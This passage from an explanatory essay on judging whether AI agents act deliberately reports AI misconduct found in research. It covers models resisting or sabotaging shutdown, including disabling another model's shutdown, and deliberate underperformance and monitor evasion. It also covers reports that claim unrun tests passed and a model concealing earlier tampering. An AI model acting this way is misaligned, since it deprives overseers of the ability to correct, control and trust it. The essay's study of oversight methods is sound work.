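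A selection of steps that works for checking an answer could work poorly for judging intent. When Zhang and colleagues labelled the steps, they left out failed attempts and repeated retries that produced nothing new, but these can be the best evidence of what an agent was trying to do. If the email agent had tried three times to enter Okafor's address before the mail program inserted Osborne's, a clip that began with the final attempt would hide the agent's earlier efforts to get it right.

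A full trace avoids this only if the reviewer notices the important part. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 people, on how users check the work of a computer-use agent. In the first, people found Magentic-UI's trace long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. In the second, the researchers tried three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and when they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process had looked "reasonable".

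For the third study, the researchers designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

The groups were small, and the participants judged whether an answer was correct, not whether an act was deliberate. But the email incident depends on a similarly small detail, that pressing Enter and clicking Send were in the same batch. A reviewer could read the whole trace, find the agent's steps reasonable, and never notice it.

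### Does displayed reasoning make an AI seem to have intentions?

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that reasoning text encourages people to see a mind at work because it resembles a person thinking aloud. It is often written in the first person and in steps, with earlier assumptions reconsidered along the way. They don't claim that this alone makes people trust an AI's judgment, and they report no experiment of their own.

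The closest experiment is in *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), where 234 people asked a chatbot for help with a bad habit and an upsetting situation. Some participants saw a panel showing the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds before its advice. The text described either its concern for the user's feelings or its reliance on expert knowledge. Other participants saw no thinking.

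People who saw the text about expertise gave the chatbot an average of 72 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 62 for those who saw no thinking. The text about feelings raised empathy ratings from 46 to 56. One participant thought the chatbot was "deliberating my circumstances", and another wrote that seeing its thoughts "did make its intentions clearer".

The researchers prompted a language model to write the displayed thinking as a short statement of values and intentions, and they generated the advice with a separate prompt that was the same for every group. So people can treat a few lines of text as a view into an AI's deliberation even when the text isn't a record of how it reached its advice. Some of the effect may come from the five-second wait, since delays alone made a chatbot seem more thoughtful in Tan and colleagues' study. Cox and colleagues also didn't ask anyone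 to rate whether the chatbot had acted deliberately.

A company's description of its product may influence a reviewer before they open the replay. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 470 participants either no video or a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated how much such models have each of 40 mental capacities, including intentions. The average rating was 2.76 out of 7 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. A second study with 604 people found the same pattern. The difference is modest, and an average over 40 capacities doesn't show how much of it came from ratings of intentions.

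Just seeing a model's output may also change people's opinions of it. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) mentions an earlier study in which people rated ChatGPT higher on agency, the capacity to plan and act, after seeing its responses to three prompts.

*Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a paper on the public's desire to punish AI, reports evidence from Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer that people mean such ratings literally. Their participants agreed that a robot really knew that harm would occur, and did not merely "know" it in a metaphorical sense. A reviewer who writes that an agent "knew" it had the wrong Sam may mean this literally too.

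### How far to trust reasoning text

Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects what caused the model's action. Suppose a hidden command on a web page made the agent email Osborne, but the agent wrote that he was the most suitable recipient. That text would be unfaithful, and a reviewer who believed it would blame the agent for a choice made by whoever planted the command.

The reasoning text is still worth reading. In the email incident, a sentence there naming Okafor would be strong evidence of a mistake, and the screen could not provide that evidence. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task, used reasoning text to assess agents' beliefs and intent. It describes the text as very useful for understanding and predicting what agents do, but adds that the text fluctuates a lot and that it is often hard to tell whether an agent acted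 intentionally. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has found that monitoring reasoning text helps it reduce misbehaviour by its models. Several OpenAI researchers also co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its newest public model, reports that Astra has more control over its reasoning text than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In some tests, Astra deliberately performed below its ability without being caught. When OpenAI asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes evaded the company's monitors.

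The model's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, more bluntly describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning text. Forkast reports that the score for control over reasoning text rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. It calls this an improvement, but the change is a setback for anyone who relies on the text as evidence.

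These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra hides its motives in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if those flags relied partly on reasoning text, a model that writes less incriminating text would draw fewer of them even if it behaved no better. OpenAI still monitors reasoning text but concludes that auditors also need other methods.

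A drop in monitorability mainly weakens the evidence for innocence that comes from finding no incriminating reasoning. Suppose that one in ten misdirected emails is deliberate and that incriminating reasoning never accompanies an accident, so finding any would prove intent however often the agent writes it. If the agent writes something incriminating before 80% of its deliberate acts, finding nothing lowers the chance that an email was deliberate from 10% to about 2% (0.02 / 0.92). If it does so before only 30% of them, the chance falls to about 7% (0.07 / 0.97).

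Incriminating text isn't conclusive either, since "Sam is the right person for this file" can look like an admission when it accompanies an accident. A model generates reasoning text on the way to its next action, rather than reporting what it remembers as a person does in a truthful confession, and the text may leave out other influences on that action. Lack and colleagues cite several studies in which reasoning text did not reflect the process behind the model's answer. The text may still seem like a confession because it is in the first person and comes just before the act.

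The text in a replay may not be the model's full reasoning. Lack and colleagues point out that products often show a summary written by a smaller model, or just a label such as "planning". A summary of the email session that read "Confirmed the recipient" would describe a check that never took place.

An agent's final report needs even more caution. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' reports with logs of their actions in a collection of 5,851 coding sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. This is partly unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. More worryingly, the further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what it had done.

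Some agents also reported results that the logs didn't support. One said that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files. The email agent might likewise finish with "I have sent the spreadsheet to Sam Okafor". A reviewer who knows the spreadsheet went to Osborne could take this for a cover-up, but the agent may only be repeating its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich state that their results do not show intent.

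## What evidence would show that an agent acted deliberately?

The students in Malle and Knobe's study described intentional action in terms of desire, belief, intention and awareness. Researchers disagree about whether an AI agent has any of these, so a reviewer needs a definition that works either way. Here, an act is deliberate to the extent that the agent selected it because it served a goal, and would have acted differently if the goal or expected result had been different. An agent doesn't have to be conscious to meet this definition.

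### Guaranteeing the result

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose testing for intent by guaranteeing a result in advance and seeing whether the agent still acts. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, Bob wouldn't light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If something else were certain to destroy the car, he would still light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would.

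They also tried this on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. This suggests the original answer was meant to get him to seek help.

The test can separate an act from its results. The agent that emailed the salary spreadsheet to Sam Osborne was presumably trying to reach Sam Okafor if it would have sent nothing had it known that Okafor already had the file. In that case, it sent the email deliberately but did not deliberately send it to Osborne.

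Harm that an agent foresees but doesn't aim for, like the damage to Alice's car, does not count as deliberate under this definition. A reviewer should therefore record separately whether the agent had information that its act would cause damage.

The definition is also very broad. A thermostat passes the test because it switches the heating off once the room is warm, whatever warmed it. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural test covers many kinds of system, and think it more appropriate to speak of intent the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. They also distinguish the intention with which someone acts from "intentional action", so applying their test to deliberate acts goes beyond their paper.

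### The objection to words like "deliberate"

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that researchers are too quick to describe AI models in such terms. It compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But when the psychologist Herb Terrace analysed every exchange between his own chimpanzee and its trainers, he found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs.

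Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in AI research, including reliance on striking anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. For example, in one study of models cheating at chess, researchers counted some unexpected moves as cheating because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also just have played badly.

They also object that a model has no single identity that an intention could belong to. An actor can play a gangster convincingly, even when improvising, but we can infer little from the performance about what he wants or how he behaves offstage.

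Defenders of intent language reply that the comparison supports them, because users deal with the role rather than the actor. If an AI assistant consistently behaves as though it had certain goals, describing those goals is a good way to predict what it will do. They also argue that studying deception requires attributing something like beliefs to the deceiver, because deceiving someone means leading them to believe something the deceiver does not.

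Both sides are partly right, and the working definition is meant to reflect that. A reviewer who calls an agent's deletion of a file deliberate is predicting that the agent would have left the file alone under certain other conditions, and she can check that prediction. It covers only the role and the kind of situation in which she checked it. Summerfield and colleagues themselves accept that words for human mental states can be part of a reasonable description of a model's behaviour.

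### What one replay can't show

The definition concerns what an agent would have done in other circumstances, but a replay shows only what it did in one. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the player has to collect a coin, which is normally at the far right of the level. Researchers trained an agent on this layout, and any recording of it there would have shown it running to the coin. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had never intended to get the coin.

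Repeated runs are necessary because models' outputs vary by chance. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to judging a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call could be a mistake, but a pattern of them suggests cheating.

However, repetition alone can't establish intent. GTA1 clicked in the wrong place for 18 steps because one of its models kept returning the wrong coordinates, and reruns might well reproduce that error. The reviewer also has to change the conditions in ways that separate the possible explanations.

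In the email case, she could make the software return a screenshot before the agent clicks Send, then vary which Sam the mail program suggests first. Here is who should receive the file under three explanations:

| First suggestion | Agent wants Okafor and checks | Agent accepts the first name without checking | Agent wants Osborne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osborne | Okafor | Osborne | Osborne |
| Okafor | Okafor | Okafor | Osborne |

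Neither row alone shows whether the agent acted deliberately. If Osborne comes first and receives the file, the agent may have been careless or may have wanted him to have it. The reviewer can tell these explanations apart by putting Okafor first. If the agent still picks Osborne, the reviewer can look for an incentive, such as a hidden command on a web page, and remove it to see whether the behaviour stops.

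Reviewers already infer agents' motives from records, as METR did from the messages and transcripts of the Hugging Face agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to consider whether an agent would have behaved even worse under different circumstances. The most direct way to find out is to rerun the agent under those circumstances.

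### Gemini and the shutdown command

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. The models were solving a series of maths problems when a message warned that requesting the next one would shut the machine down. According to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Someone reading the records of those runs might conclude that o3 was trying to survive.

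Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its reasoning text suggested another motive. Whenever the model failed to comply after being told in advance to allow a shutdown, it wrote that it had to finish the maths task or save its progress. The researchers then changed the conditions and ran each version 1,000 times:

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
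|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning to comply with a shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, shutdown only after the task | 100% |

If Gemini had been trying to survive, it should also have resisted when the shutdown came after the task, and should have been more likely to resist when threatened with being wiped, but neither happened. The clarified instructions also removed the resistance in o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, over 500 runs. Google DeepMind concludes that the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions rather than a survival drive, though it does not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

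The reruns changed the explanation for Gemini's attempts to disable the shutdown script, but the attempts were still deliberate by the working definition. Gemini apparently made them because disabling the script would let it finish the task, and it stopped when finishing the task no longer took priority. Ward and colleagues similarly say that a robot sent to fetch coffee would intentionally resist being switched off if resisting were necessary to get the coffee.

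The figures also include behaviour that wasn't resistance. Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, even listing the files in a folder. Sometimes the model issued no command as a mistaken way of accepting the shutdown. The clarified instructions both corrected that mistake and set the priority, so the priority can't account for the whole rise from 84% to 100%.

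One commenter on the post preferred a different explanation, that the model recognises that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals but gives more weight to explicit instructions. This also fits the results, and it is more worrying because nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues later ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. They found that resistance depended on the wording and position of the instruction. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

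Thorstad thinks the study provides some evidence that current models resist shutdown in some situations, but not that they would resist when the result would be catastrophic. The study tested only one task, in which resisting did no significant harm, and most of the remaining resistance came from one model.

Ambiguous or forceful instructions may not explain every case. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which Gemini 3 Flash, after interacting positively with another AI model, disabled that model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials. One of the researchers told Fortune that the prompts had not stressed completing a task. To show that the friendly history mattered, the researchers would need to compare these trials with others in which the models had no such history.

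### When a changed condition misleads

In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson used reruns to investigate several kinds of suspicious behaviour. In one test, DeepSeek's R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself explained that it had made an evaluation too easy, so that nobody could properly assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. When asked afterwards whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 answered no 46.9% of the time, compared with 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing employee.

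If R1 had been concealing the tampering mainly because it opposed such weapons, who wrote the note should have made little difference. Aditya and Gerson tentatively conclude that R1 was trying to be consistent with its earlier self. They also checked that R1 understood the question. When the earlier copy had tampered with the test just for fun, R1 hid this in only one of 86 runs.

Another test shows why reviewers should check a model's stated reasons. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email for a company whose main client was using its technology to monitor ethnic minorities. It warned the investors in 65% of runs. When it had to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors every time and ethical concerns 84% of the time. But removing the ethical problem reduced the warnings to 35%, while removing the risk to investors reduced them only to 54%. The warnings nearly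 disappeared (about 3%) only when the researchers removed several reasons together. An agent may therefore still act deliberately after one incentive is removed, because it has other reasons to do so.

Changing a condition may also fail to change the factor the researcher meant to change. In a third test, R1 often gave wrong answers on purpose after reading that a score above 50% would lead to "unlearning". Aditya and Gerson suspected that it thought the user wanted a low score. When they added a sentence saying that the aim was to measure its maximum ability, it still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. More thorough changes reduced this to 6.3%. A researcher who had tried only the extra sentence might have wrongly rejected their explanation.

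Even the thorough changes leave room for disagreement. Aditya and Gerson found a similar drop for o3. But in the discussion under *Why did my model do that?*, one of them regretted stating their conclusion so strongly, because they couldn't read o3's full reasoning.

Changing a scenario to test intent can also affect the agent's behavior in other ways. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, the model refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had meant to teach him, but the added sentence may have alerted the model to what it was translating or made it put more weight on avoiding harm. Telling the email agent that Osborne already has the spreadsheet would cause the same problem, because it would reveal that there are two Sams.

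### A procedure for reviewers

The following procedure combines these methods with the research on video. None of its steps has support from an experiment on human reviewers judging the intent of agents, and the table separates what researchers have measured from what is inference:

| Step | Support from experiments | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish the facts at any playback speed | Slow motion helped referees identify fouls at corner kicks | That it also helps with events on a computer screen |
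| 2. Judge timing from the trace | Measurements show that much of an agent's pause can be software or server delay | That reviewers judge intent better when they know this |
| 3. Watch the incident at its recorded speed | Slow motion raised lay viewers' ratings of intent, but findings for football officials conflict | That agent replays have the same effect |
| 4. View the agent's inputs and actions together | Equal-focus filming reduced the camera perspective bias | That a balanced screen layout does the same |
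| 5. Record a judgment before reading other people's opinions | None from the studies of video or agent replays | That this keeps reviewers' errors more independent |
| 6. Rerun the incident under changed conditions | Reruns changed the explanation for several models' behaviour | That the reruns resemble the original incident closely enough |

The division between the first and third steps follows football's rule on replay speed, which allows slow motion mainly for checking facts. For the deleted file, the reviewer can slow the replay down to see where the cursor was when the warning appeared, then check the trace to see whether the model had received the warning before it ordered the deletion. The reviewer needs the trace even if the replay is labeled with its speed, because the label can't show what the model had received.

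For the fourth step, she needs the user's instruction, the screenshots or page text that the model received, and its actions in order. She also needs the model's reasoning text, but only as a source of possible explanations, because it may not reflect how the model chose its actions. She should write down separate judgments of intent and blame and state her confidence. Without this record, she may later remember having agreed with her colleagues all along.

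The last step requires the same model version, instructions and starting files, in a copy of the system where another mistake would do no harm. If the act occurs in 1% of runs, she needs about 300 unchanged runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Even zero failures in 1,000 runs, as with Gemini's clarified instructions, is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

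Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. In 89% of the runs where Gemini disobeyed the advance warning to allow a shutdown, its reasoning text included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The reviewer should search the reasoning text for such remarks and compare the runs with and without them. When Aditya and Gerson did this for Kimi, its behaviour hardly differed between the two groups.

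### The missing experiment

An experiment could test the third and fourth steps directly by showing people the same agent incidents in different forms. The researchers would first rerun each incident to find out what caused it. They might count a deletion as deliberate only if it recurred in at least 95 of 100 unchanged runs and in no more than five of 100 runs without the incentive. They might count an incident as an accident only if the agent avoided the harm in at least 95 of 100 runs when it received the crucial information before acting.

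This standard would be much better than a panel's opinion, but a recorded run could be one of the exceptions, so the researchers should also check its trace. They would need deliberate acts and accidents that look similar on screen and do similar harm. Otherwise, people could do well just by calling the worst incidents deliberate.

They would then randomly assign each participant to one playback speed (recorded speed, 0.25x or 8x) and one view (the screen alone, or the screen with the instruction, reasoning text and actions). Participants would keep the same speed and view throughout, because people who see several speeds can compare them. A fourth speed group could watch each clip four times at recorded speed, to separate the effect of slow motion from the effect of longer viewing.

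For each incident, participants would rate intent from 1 to 7 and then choose "deliberate" or "accidental". The ratings would show whether replay speed or camera viewpoint shifts people's judgments, and the choices would show whether either one makes people more accurate or only more suspicious.

The number of participants depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. A gap of 0.4 standard deviations is a reasonable target, because it is in the middle of the range that Turner and colleagues found with real police footage. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided 5% test, the number of people in each group is:

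n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.4² = 98

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Three speed groups would need about 294 people in total, with half of each group assigned to each view. If the true gap were 0.35, as in one of the experiments with Page's confession, each group would need 128 people. Testing whether slow motion matters more in one view than in the other would take far more people. Detecting a difference of 0.4 between the two slow-motion effects would require about 196 people in each of the four combinations of speed and view.

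Extra participants can't make up for having only one incident, because the effect of slow motion may vary between incidents. Suppose the effect averages 0.4 standard deviations but varies between incidents with a standard deviation of 0.3. The effect for any single incident could then plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 1.0. A study of one incident with many participants would measure that incident's effect precisely but wouldn't show whether it was typical. With 24 incidents, the margin of error from this variation falls to about 0.12 (1.96 × 0.3 / √24). Twelve could be deliberate and twelve accidental, preferably from several agents and tasks.
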